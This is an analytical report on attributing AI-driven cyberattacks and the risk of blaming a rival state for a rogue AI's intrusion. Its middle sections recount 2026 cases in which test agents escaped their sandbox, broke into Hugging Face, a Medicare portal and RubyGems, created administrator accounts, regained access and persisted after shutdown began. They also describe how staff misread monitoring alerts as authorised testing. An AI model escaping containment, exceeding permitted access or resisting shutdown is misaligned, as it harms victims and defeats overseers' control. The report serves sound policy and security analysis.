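The training encouraged some good habits, but it seems to have led analysts to neglect the tribes' sizes, which Heuer's steps do not mention. This is a serious drawback for rogue AI, because its rarity is one of the main facts an analyst must consider. Few of the trained analysts followed the method fully, and only five ranked the tribes purely by the evidence against them, as it requires. Dhami and colleagues tested a small group on a tidy puzzle, so their result does not rule out a modest benefit, though they see no reason to expect the method to do better on messier problems.

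Other tests had similar results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) found that the method reduced people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among people with no experience of analysis. A later British experiment, which used the version that the Cabinet Office teaches and a scenario based on the Iraq case, found no statistically significant effect on that tendency. The possibility that somebody was being deceptive had the most influence on whether participants judged information to be credible, which is worrying for a crisis in which everyone expects deception.

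A statistical remedy did better with the same 50 analysts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, adjusted each person's probabilities so that they added up properly and then combined several people's answers, which cut the average error by 61%. This would work less well if all the analysts shared a false assumption, as analysts did on Iraq. It also can't recover a hypothesis that nobody included, so listing the alternatives, the first step of Heuer's method, is still worth doing even if the scoring is not.

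### In defence of the analysts

All these cases look clearer now than they did then. Wohlstetter made this point about Pearl Harbor, where the important signals are easy to pick out once the target is known. Heuer's chapter on hindsight, from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes experiments in which people could not correct for hindsight bias even after psychologists had explained it to them, and members of a commission of inquiry presumably can't either.

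The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* defends Israel's conception by arguing that every intelligence service needs working assumptions, and that having one that turns out to be wrong does not make its analysts dogmatic. Analysts may also be less biased than their critics suppose. When 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets worked on puzzles with two competing hypotheses, about two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, and 19% relied only on supporting evidence.

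Inquiries also give a biased sample of warnings, because governments appoint commissions after disasters, not after analysts correctly ignore a warning. The Egyptian build-up of May 1973 is on record mainly because Egypt attacked that October. Most warnings of rogue AI would probably be false too. Suppose a national cybersecurity centre examines 1,000 unexplained intrusions in a year, and a rogue AI is responsible for one of them. If staff wrongly suspect a rogue AI in 5% of the others, they will raise about 50 false alarms, and their superiors will soon stop listening.

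How much this matters depends on how expensive it is to respond to a false alarm. Israel could act on a warning only by calling up its reserves, which was too expensive to do every time Egypt held an exercise. Asking AI developers and cloud companies to search their records is much cheaper, and a government can do it while still suspecting the rival.

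## How AI-run hacking campaigns have been traced to human sponsors

AI developers have found intruders by searching their own records, although most of those they have exposed were people using AI as a tool. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the hackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

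### GTG-1002

Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Human operators chose the targets and approved a few important steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. The operators gave these approvals to Claude, not to any machine in the victim's network, so the victim's investigators would have seen only what the AI did.

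Anthropic concluded that Claude was doing most of the work because requests arrived at several operations per second, and because Claude took in large amounts of stolen data but produced little text. Anthropic could also see that the operators had told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. This is good evidence of human operators, since somebody had to invent the story and choose whom to attack.

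Anthropic published much less about the sponsor. Its report states Chinese state sponsorship as fact without giving evidence. It includes no prompts, account details or internet addresses, and does not name the victims. It says the intruders appear to have handed their access to other teams, which suggests an organisation, but many organisations could work that way. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* notes that Anthropic had high confidence in the attribution. Anthropic was working with the authorities and may have had evidence it couldn't publish, but outsiders can't tell whether that evidence was as strong as an intercepted order or as weak as a few accounts registered in China.

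Some researchers doubted that the campaign had been very effective, because Anthropic had disclosed that Claude invented some of its findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Others wanted more technical detail, such as sample prompts. These critics mostly questioned how dangerous the campaign was. On attribution, *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, by airiskexplorer, notes that many people wondered why a Chinese group would use an American model and increase its risk of being caught. The choice of model is weak evidence against a Chinese sponsor, because Claude may simply have been the best tool available. Chinese officials rejected the accusation, but Anthropic had published nothing specific for them to rebut.

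"State-sponsored" can also mean several things. Just Security describes many of China's state-affiliated hacking groups as businesses that break into a wide range of organisations and sell what they steal to government and commercial customers, and suggests that GTG-1002 fits this pattern. If so, the Chinese government could be a customer without having ordered any particular break-in, and a spy looking for an order would find none.

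### Operators who left their files exposed

In 2026, investigators have published better evidence about some operators, often because an AI agent or its owner left files where anyone could read them. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used Telegram to instruct an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. When the hacker told the agent to start a file server, it shared his entire home directory instead of a separate folder, exposing his target lists, passwords for AI services and logs of the agent's work. The hacker was otherwise fairly careful, and the agent made the kind of mistake that investigators usually hope a person will make.

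Unit 42 concluded that the hacker, who used the names "knaithe" and "KnYuan", was based in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. It relied partly on his activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and did not link him to the Chinese government. The targets alone would have been confusing, because the agent attacked systems inside China indiscriminately while the hacker spent several days attacking a Malaysian government body by hand. An analyst who saw only the Malaysian attack might well have suspected espionage by China.

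The logs may also preserve little evidence of a human order. From one session on 7 May 2026, Unit 42 recovered the hacker's initial task but no further instructions. The agent tried to break into one type of software, abandoned it as not worth the effort, surveyed ten other product families and picked a new target. Without the first message, the rest of the log would have looked like an AI searching for computers to break into without being asked.

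In November 2026, the security company Acronis described another lone operator in *BOSSAI*. Working from Taiwan, he used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. Acronis could not establish whether he had any affiliation and presumed that he wanted money. Most people would suspect Beijing if an attack like this one, launched from within Taiwan, hit the emergency services during a confrontation with China.

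The operator had told his AI agents not to bother him, and they made some choices he might not have made. They skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it out of scope, so the list of victims partly reflected how the agents interpreted their instructions.

CloudSEK, another security company, also identified a hacker's methods from files in his working directory. He had used Telegram to assign intrusions to a fleet of agents, which sent him stolen passwords and the proceeds of cryptocurrency mining. Such payments are good evidence of a human beneficiary, although they don't rule out a state that needs cash.

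Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which the attacker told investigators during negotiations that AI agents had carried out the intrusion. In less than ten hours, the intrusion had an impact that human teams would normally need about two weeks to achieve. The agents left recognisable traces, including structured text files for passing notes between sessions, characteristic folders and bursts of requests to several models at once. A rogue AI could leave all of these traces too, but the ransom negotiations pointed to a person, because an escaped agent with no use for money would probably not start any.

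### Language, models and targets

On 16 November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes it to Russian speakers. The system, which Google calls "exploit_agent", studied software updates to identify the flaws they fixed, then attacked computers that had not yet installed them. Stolen data on one of its servers came from French media, entertainment and education websites.

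Google did not name a group or a state. Its attribution rests on Russian comments in the code, including in a configuration file that tells the user where to enter the keys for AI services (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). "Russian-speaking" is suitably cautious, since millions of people outside Russia speak the language and an AI model can write comments in it. But readers may miss the distinction between Russian speakers and Russia. The Lithuanian news site 15min included "Russian sabotage" among the keywords for its story.

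The configuration file is stronger evidence that a person was behind the campaign than that Russia was. Its instructions are for somebody who will supply keys and run the system, and the system's only apparent purpose is to break into computers. People can be responsible for the attacks on French websites without having approved each one.

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a campaign that used a modified version of Cairn, an AI tool for security testing. The evidence included Cairn's records of its work. In August and September, human operators ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations. They chose the targets and goals, sometimes supplied research, and could step in while Cairn was working. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) summarises the findings.

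Unit 42 had moderate confidence that the campaign was collecting intelligence in connection with China. It cited instructions in Chinese, the use of Chinese models and the choice of targets, but said the evidence did not confirm that the Chinese government was involved. It thought one person or a small group was probably responsible.

A model's nationality is weak evidence of who sponsored a hacking campaign. GTG-1002 used an American model despite its reported Chinese sponsor, and the BOSSAI operator in Taiwan tried Chinese ones. Many Chinese models are free to download, so hackers anywhere can run them. A Chinese speaker may also be more likely to choose a Chinese model, regardless of employer, so the language and the models shouldn't count as two independent clues. The targets are probably stronger evidence, because American defence policy and semiconductors are obvious subjects for Chinese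 intelligence.

The case most like the blockade scenario took place in Taiwan in July 2026. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports that eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems over four days and changed tactics when they met obstacles. *Taiwan targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Taipei Times) reports that the intruders compromised at least 85 government accounts before moving on to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

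The Israeli company Dream, which discovered the intrusion, did not attribute it to a specific group, but press reports referred to "suspected Chinese hackers". Part of the evidence was the language of internal communications linked to the operation. The Taipei Times says these were in simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China, while TechRadar says they were in a form widely used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. An AI agent can write either form, so neither would establish who directed the operation.

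It was still reasonable to suspect China. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.5 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025, as TechRadar notes, and the intruders' targets would suit a state preparing for a conflict. But an analyst can use the frequency of other attacks only to judge how strongly to suspect China before examining this one. Taiwan's digital ministry declined to comment, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to reporters.

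Investigators in Japan were more reluctant to name a sponsor. After several Japanese companies disclosed data leaks, the country's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, examined the attackers' servers. *連続不正アクセス事案の攻撃手法に関する調査* (2026) confirms that the attackers used AI, and adds that they also used the servers to attack services intended for other countries.

GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026) identified the tool on one set of attack infrastructure as ARTEX, an autonomous system for security testing. A few days earlier, the company had inferred from victims' logs that an AI was probably responsible, and the server confirmed it. The infrastructure had been used to target about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same industry. This narrow selection suggests that a person chose the targets, but does not reveal who. The security company CrowdStrike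 had linked ARTEX to similar attacks on South Korean financial firms, which it attributed to an "unknown threat actor".

Some coverage focused on where the tool came from. Ziegler (2026) used the German headline *Japanische Sicherheitsfirma findet Hinweise auf chinesische KI hinter den jüngsten Cyberangriffen* ("Japanese security firm finds signs of Chinese AI behind the latest cyberattacks"). The claim is about the AI system, but a reader could easily take it to be about the sponsor.

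The attacks may not have shared a sponsor. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that most of the suspected servers hosted AI tools such as ARTEX. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), researchers at TrendAI examined three other server environments used against Japan and found no evidence that they shared an operator. The researchers did not know which models the attackers had used.

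In one of TrendAI's cases, a human hacker, helped by an AI, was trying to get large amounts of AI computing capacity cheaply. Stolen computing capacity is therefore not a reliable sign of a rogue AI.

### What provider logs add

Most of these investigations began with a server or a victim's network. An AI developer's logs can add account and payment records, which may lead to a customer, and prompts, which show what somebody asked the model to do. The timing of messages can help distinguish a person's occasional decisions from the agent's continuous work. By September 2026, Anthropic's reports on misuse had given GTG labels to at least 37 groups.

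In the Zhuhai case, OpenAI's safety records complemented other evidence. The hacker had configured Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to limit the storage of its responses, and Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations from his server. The setting did not affect those records. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that it had refused some of his requests and had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

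Investigators relying on provider logs can also identify the wrong customer. The Zhuhai hacker used Claude Code and Codex through a third-party proxy, which made his requests harder to trace. In the ransomware case, the agents stole keys to the victim's cloud services and used the victim's AI account for further work. SecurityBrief describes a similar case reported by Google, in which an intruder switched on AI services inside a victim's cloud account. In cases like these, the provider's billing records would lead investigators to the victim.

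Investigators often have no provider logs to consult. Just Security argues that Anthropic could detect and stop GTG-1002 only because the group used a proprietary model. The BOSSAI operator first tried commercial models, which helped him build his system but repeatedly refused to carry out attacks. He then switched to models running on his own computers that had been altered to remove such refusals. They worked less well, but no company could see what he asked them to do. Stronger safeguards may therefore push some attackers towards models that leave no provider logs, making their attacks harder to attribute.

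The Zhuhai hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own service, so the company probably had the fullest record of his conversations. But an American or Taiwanese investigator would struggle to get that record from a Chinese company, especially during a blockade.

A developer also has different incentives when its own model has escaped. Anthropic could present GTG-1002 as an attack by outsiders who had deceived Claude. If a developer's logs showed that nobody had ordered an attack, publishing them would mean admitting that its product had caused the damage. The developer might still publish them, but blaming a foreign state would be easier.

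### Did the evidence establish a human?

The cases differ in what investigators concluded about the sponsor and in how well they showed that a human was involved.

| Case | Whom investigators named | Main public evidence | How well it establishes a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Anthropic's account of its records; none published for the sponsor | Well, if Anthropic's account is accurate |
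| Zhuhai hacker | An individual; no state | Exposed files, aliases, GitHub activity | Very well |
| BOSSAI | An individual in Taiwan; money presumed | Exposed systems and the operator's prompts | Very well |
| Ransomware case | An extortionist; no state | Ransom negotiations | Well |
| Cairn campaign | A link to China, with moderate confidence | Task records, language, models and targets | Well |
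| Google's exploit_agent | Russian speakers | Comments and a configuration file | Fairly well, through the design of the system |
| Taiwanese government | Suspected Chinese hackers; no specific group | Language and targets | Partly assumed |
| ARTEX in Japan | Nobody | Attack servers and a narrow choice of targets | Partly assumed |

Human involvement is partly assumed in the last two cases, but a person probably installed the attack tools and chose the targets, so a rogue AI is not a likely explanation. Investigators may also have better evidence than they have published. However, the Zhuhai agent fetched attack code from GitHub on its own initiative, so finding a public attack tool on a server does not prove that a person put it there.

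The coherence of a campaign's targets is not a reliable test of human direction either. Otto notes that the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face did not appear to be aiming at specific targets. The Zhuhai agent was similarly indiscriminate, but a person had sent it out. Coherent targeting is stronger evidence that a person directed an attack than indiscriminate targeting is that nobody did.

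These cases also overrepresent human involvement. Several came to light because investigators found an operator's files, so they were bound to find a human behind the activity. Security companies look mainly for groups of hackers because their customers pay them to. Still, people were probably behind every case in the table, and an analyst in 2026 would be right to start by looking for a human operator.

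The most useful evidence is what somebody asked the agent to do. An instruction alone doesn't establish that a person ordered the attack, because a rogue AI will usually have started with one too. The Zhuhai agent was told to hack. The agent in the blockade case would also have a human user, a first prompt and perhaps a paid account, so an investigator who checked only for those could mistake the customer for the attacker.

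## What happened when AI agents intruded without orders in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had asked them to. Only these incidents can show what investigators do when there is no human sponsor to find. The best documented is the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test consists of roughly 900 problems in which a model has to turn a known software bug into a working attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and reached the open internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke in. OpenAI later found that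 the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI monitoring, ended it by 13 July and made it public three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", which took many thousands of separate actions across a swarm of short-lived computing environments. Within days, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it had not identified the model they ran on, their operator or any sponsor. It had reported the attack to law enforcement.

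| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Detects the intrusion and ends it | Does not notice the intrusion |
| 16 | Announces that an AI agent system broke in | – |
| 17 | – | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | – | Receives an alert about its own research network |
| 20 | Compares evidence with OpenAI | Recognises its agents and starts to contain them |
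| 21 | – | Admits publicly that its models were responsible |

According to the entry for 17 July, OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the break-in, asked the victim whether OpenAI itself had been harmed. Security Affairs' *Reuters*, a summary of the news agency's investigation, dates the first conversation between the two companies to on or around 20 July, perhaps because Reuters' sources did not count a customer's enquiry. Skybrian-links' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* records that an OpenAI spokeswoman said Reuters' reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

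### What people supposed in the meantime

Most of the activity in the Hugging Face intrusion came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and which was running without safeguards because OpenAI wanted to see its full ability. Hugging Face had guessed that somebody either tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safety rules or used a freely downloadable model that had none. In either case, a person would have wanted to hack Hugging Face and looked for a suitable tool.

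The company also described using AI to separate the real damage from "decoy activity". That label may be another case of reading a human motive into a machine's behaviour. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. A long series of failed attempts could easily look like an effort to distract.

OODA Loop's *How the Futuristic Hack by Rogue OpenAI Models Unfolded* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, noticed something odd in the logs. The intruder was interested only in cybersecurity datasets. "Human attackers, they don't want that," he recalled thinking. "They want something they could sell." Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical report, was struck by the agent's caution. Whenever it sent a cloud service a command that could destroy something, it asked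 the service to simulate the action instead of carrying it out.

These clues were good evidence that the intruder was not an ordinary criminal, but they did not point to a rogue AI in particular. An intelligence service might also want research on hacking and would take care not to break things. In a standoff, an analyst could have used Wolf's and Carreira's observations to build a case against a state.

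Nobody seems to have blamed a rival state for the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face named no country. The day before OpenAI's admission, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the company had not publicly attributed the attack, and mentioned state-backed hackers only as people starting to build such tools. Accounts published after the admission don't mention an earlier accusation against a state. What officials thought privately is unknown. Hugging Face had called the FBI, but Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation, and the FBI declined to comment to Forlini.

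On 17 July Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, posted a thread about the dangers of freely downloadable Chinese models. He predicted that people would notice the danger when an agent "escaped from a Chinese lab". *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* (Afonin, 2026) points out that an agent had just escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco, and finds no evidence that Ball knew. Ball was not accusing China of anything, but his example suggests that suspicion might have fallen on China if an official had needed a culprit that week. This fits Biderman's remark that a Chinese model's break-in would have counted as cyberwarfare.

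### How the two companies made the match

OpenAI recognised its agents partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity inside its own research network, and nothing at first connected it with Hugging Face. Staff investigated and found that the agents had been keeping files in an account at another company's storage service. The files included credentials for accessing Hugging Face's systems.

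On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face also said that its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies then had three separate links between their investigations.

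Even these three links did not rule out that someone had ordered the attack. A foreign hacker who had broken into OpenAI and worked from its computers could have left the same links. OpenAI could rule this out because it had the records of the test its agents were trying to pass.

The match also depended on both companies being willing to share information. If OpenAI had suspected its agents and said nothing, Hugging Face would have had a server name but no explanation. In the blockade case, the software company wouldn't know that it had anything relevant to share.

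Hugging Face was also free to use a Chinese model in its investigation. American commercial models had refused to analyse its logs because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. An American power company might not be allowed to use a Chinese model during a confrontation with China. If it did, and the analysis indicated that China was not responsible, few people in Washington would trust the result.

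### The agents carried on after the victim was safe

Hugging Face had removed the agents from its systems by 13 July, but it could not stop them at their source. On 19 July, agents were still breaking into more of OpenAI's research network. That day, agents running a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including some for its security monitoring tool.

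Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July the company had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. A victim that only repairs its own network and blames a foreign state would leave such accounts and models active.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to intervene. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes on a shared internal system, and an internal team saw some agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning of the research network. The staff on duty traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, they found that someone had gained administrator control of the shared system, and took it offline. Tests of hacking ability resumed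 two days later, and agents were on the internet again the day after that.

"Authorised testing" is one of the default explanations that could hide a rogue AI, and in this case the scanning did come from a test. Knowing this seems to have reassured the staff, but it should have alarmed them because the agents were doing things the test did not allow. People familiar with OpenAI's work told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. This record gives governments little reason to expect a developer to notice an escape quickly.

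### The Australian Medicare portal

The second well-documented case began early on 19 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia failed to get non-public data from the national health statistics institute. It then broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

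Ministers released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident in November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
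| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | By about this date, the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator know | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It took at least four more weeks to tell the Australians. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody at the agency noticed it for a day and a half. Staff then spent several days checking whether the flaw was real.

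The break-in went unnoticed and was then reported late, but it was not misattributed. The documents show no Australian official investigating it before the email arrived. The email also named who was responsible, so staff never had to work that out themselves. The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and 83 of those passed before OpenAI wrote to anyone in the government. That delay supports the case for legal deadlines on reporting, but it is weak evidence of whether Canberra would have blamed Beijing if it had found the intruder first.

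The intrusion might have been blamed on a rival state, because the agent targeted a government system after trying another, and the data had no obvious resale value. An intelligence service collecting information about Australia could have done the same.

### What outsiders found in public data

Other incidents came to light because people outside OpenAI investigated. The most revealing was at RubyGems, a public repository where programmers share packages of Ruby code. On 12 May, Maciej Mensfeld of its security team announced "a major malicious attack" and said that RubyGems had paused new registrations. Hundreds of suspicious packages had appeared, and The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) puts the total for May at more than 2,000.

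At the time, security researchers looked for a human attacker and found the behaviour strange. An article carried by Blizine (2026), probably about part of the same activity, describes a "threat actor" who had built an automated program that could have spread from machine to machine, but who was using it to collect information that anyone could read. Wolf faced a very similar puzzle two months later. In both cases, people saw that the intruder's aims made no sense for a criminal, but they did not conclude that an AI was acting without orders.

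The explanation came on 11 September, four months after the attack. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, worked from the packages themselves, which were still public. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, summarises three clues:

- Many packages had "oai" in their name, their author field or a fake email address.
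- The agents were fetching similar material, with similar tricks, to agents that had taken over a disused wiki, and OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.
- The code looked as if a language model had written it.

Willison finds the second clue the most convincing, and he is probably right, because it is harder to imitate the habits of agents whose activity nobody has yet described. The other clues could more easily come from a human, since anyone can type "oai" into a form and many hackers now have a model write their code.

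Many of the packages also collected documents from British government websites, and one agent had labelled its own program a "malicious crawler" for papers from Southwark, a London borough. The documents were public, and the agents were presumably doing a research task. But the label would have looked like a confession to spying if a British investigator had found it during a confrontation with Russia.

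OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison thought that either the company could not find the attack in its own records, or it had found it and kept quiet. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, supports the first explanation. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was involved only after the Nightingale Collective, Von Arx's AI safety group, had found it. OpenAI could have used its logs to establish responsibility much sooner, but it didn't know to search them.

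In September, according to the same story, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. He believes that catching this at the time could have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI and the researchers who reviewed his work found no evidence connecting the May probing to the break-in, so any benefit would have come from the earlier warning. OpenAI had described part of the May activity in its own report, but the researchers thought the probing went further.

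Deutscher (2026) reports in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, traced three more campaigns. Transluce attributed two to OpenAI's agents, one against an Australian government website and one against Data USA, a service that displays American public statistics. In the third, agents tried to download a file from a digital library at the University of New Mexico, failed, and began scanning the site for weaknesses. Their methods were similar to those in the other two campaigns, but it was unclear whose agents they were.

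Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, spent 48 hours examining public traces of this activity between March and September. They found signs that agents had probed a wider range of sites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. The agents seem to have been looking for health, trade and education statistics, but someone who did not know this could mistake the list of sites for a foreign intelligence service's targets. The investigators did not find that the agents had reached sensitive data, but they could not rule it out because some records were erased or inaccessible.

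All these researchers began after OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in, so unlike the original victims, they knew that such agents existed and had examples of how they behaved. An agent from a different developer, with different behaviour, would be harder to recognise. Researchers who know one culprit may also blame it for intrusions it did not commit, so Transluce was sensible to leave the New Mexico case open.

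By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

### A test in calm conditions

No government is known to have accused a rival of any of these intrusions, let alone punished one, which is real evidence against the claim. Hugging Face said publicly that it did not know who was responsible, and it had the right answer nine days after the break-in began. By comparison, the Pentagon took about three weeks to clear Iraq in Solar Sunrise, and Kaspersky took 27 days to clear North Korea over Olympic Destroyer.

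But few of the cases could have led to a wrong accusation, because that requires a victim who has noticed an intrusion and doesn't yet know who is behind it. Among the incidents with a reasonably full public record, this happened only at Hugging Face and RubyGems. If half of all such cases led a government to blame a foreign state, two in a row would still pass without an accusation 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). If the rate were 30%, this would happen 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Two cases without an accusation are therefore some evidence against a very high rate, but they are too few to distinguish a moderate risk from a negligible one.

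The two victims also had neither the power nor a reason to retaliate against a state. Afonin calls the Hugging Face break-in "the best possible version of this failure", because it happened to a friendly company with a capable security team. On the day OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). During a blockade, a Chinese ministry would be unlikely to say this about an American laboratory, or an American agency about a Chinese one.

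Once the cause was known, politicians and journalists treated the incident as a problem with AI. Two members of the US Congress cited it as an example when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) describes a Chinese newspaper's discussion of how defenders could recognise risky behaviour by agents. People in both countries can evidently accept that an AI acted on its own when its developer has said so. These incidents did not test whether they would accept this from a developer in the rival country, or without any admission.

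The damage was small as well. Elastic, a security company, notes that the only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was solutions to hacking exercises in five datasets. Nobody lost power or water, and no official had to explain to the public why it had happened. Hugging Face could wait a week, from the end of the intrusion until 20 July, to find out whose agents they were, but a government dealing with a blackout probably could not wait that long.

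## How governments have handled ambiguous incidents in recent great-power tension

Since 2016, Western governments have faced several incidents in which the harm seemed serious, nobody knew who was responsible and a rival was the obvious suspect. No known rogue AI was involved, but officials had to decide, as a government would after the blackout, whether to punish the rival before they knew who had done it. They had the least time to decide in November 2022, after an explosion in a Polish village.

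### The missile at Przewodów

On 15 November 2022 Russia fired around 100 missiles at Ukraine, mostly at its power grid. At 15:40 an explosion at a grain facility in Przewodów, about six kilometres inside Poland, killed two men. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, so a deliberate Russian strike could have brought the whole alliance into the war.

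| Time in Poland | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 November, evening | The Associated Press quotes an anonymous American intelligence official who says Russian missiles crossed into Poland. Latvia's defence minister and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, blame Russia. The Pentagon says it cannot corroborate the reports. |
| Evening | Polish ministers hold an emergency meeting, put some military units on higher readiness and ask journalists not to publish unconfirmed information. |
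| Around midnight | Poland's foreign ministry describes the missile as "Russian-made" and summons the Russian ambassador. President Andrzej Duda says there is no clear evidence of who fired it. |
| 16 November, early hours | President Biden, at a summit in Bali, meets allied leaders and says the trajectory makes a launch from Russia unlikely. |
| Around midday | Duda and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, say that a Ukrainian air defence missile was probably responsible and that they see no sign of a deliberate attack. |

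The phrase "Russian-made" could have misled people badly, because Ukraine and Russia both use the S-300, a Soviet-designed air defence missile. Identifying the weapon from its wreckage would not necessarily show who had fired it. That night, Duda publicly distinguished between where the missile was made and who had fired it, while many people were treating these as the same question.

NATO could answer the second question quickly because one of its aircraft had tracked the missile on radar. Ukraine was also firing interceptors at the time, which provided a plausible innocent explanation. Poland had a cautious option in Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which lets a member call for consultations without claiming that anyone has attacked it. The Polish government considered using it that evening and decided the next day that it didn't need to.

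Direct contact with Moscow contributed little. America's top general, Mark Milley, said his staff had tried and failed to reach his Russian counterpart. The Associated Press withdrew its story the next day.

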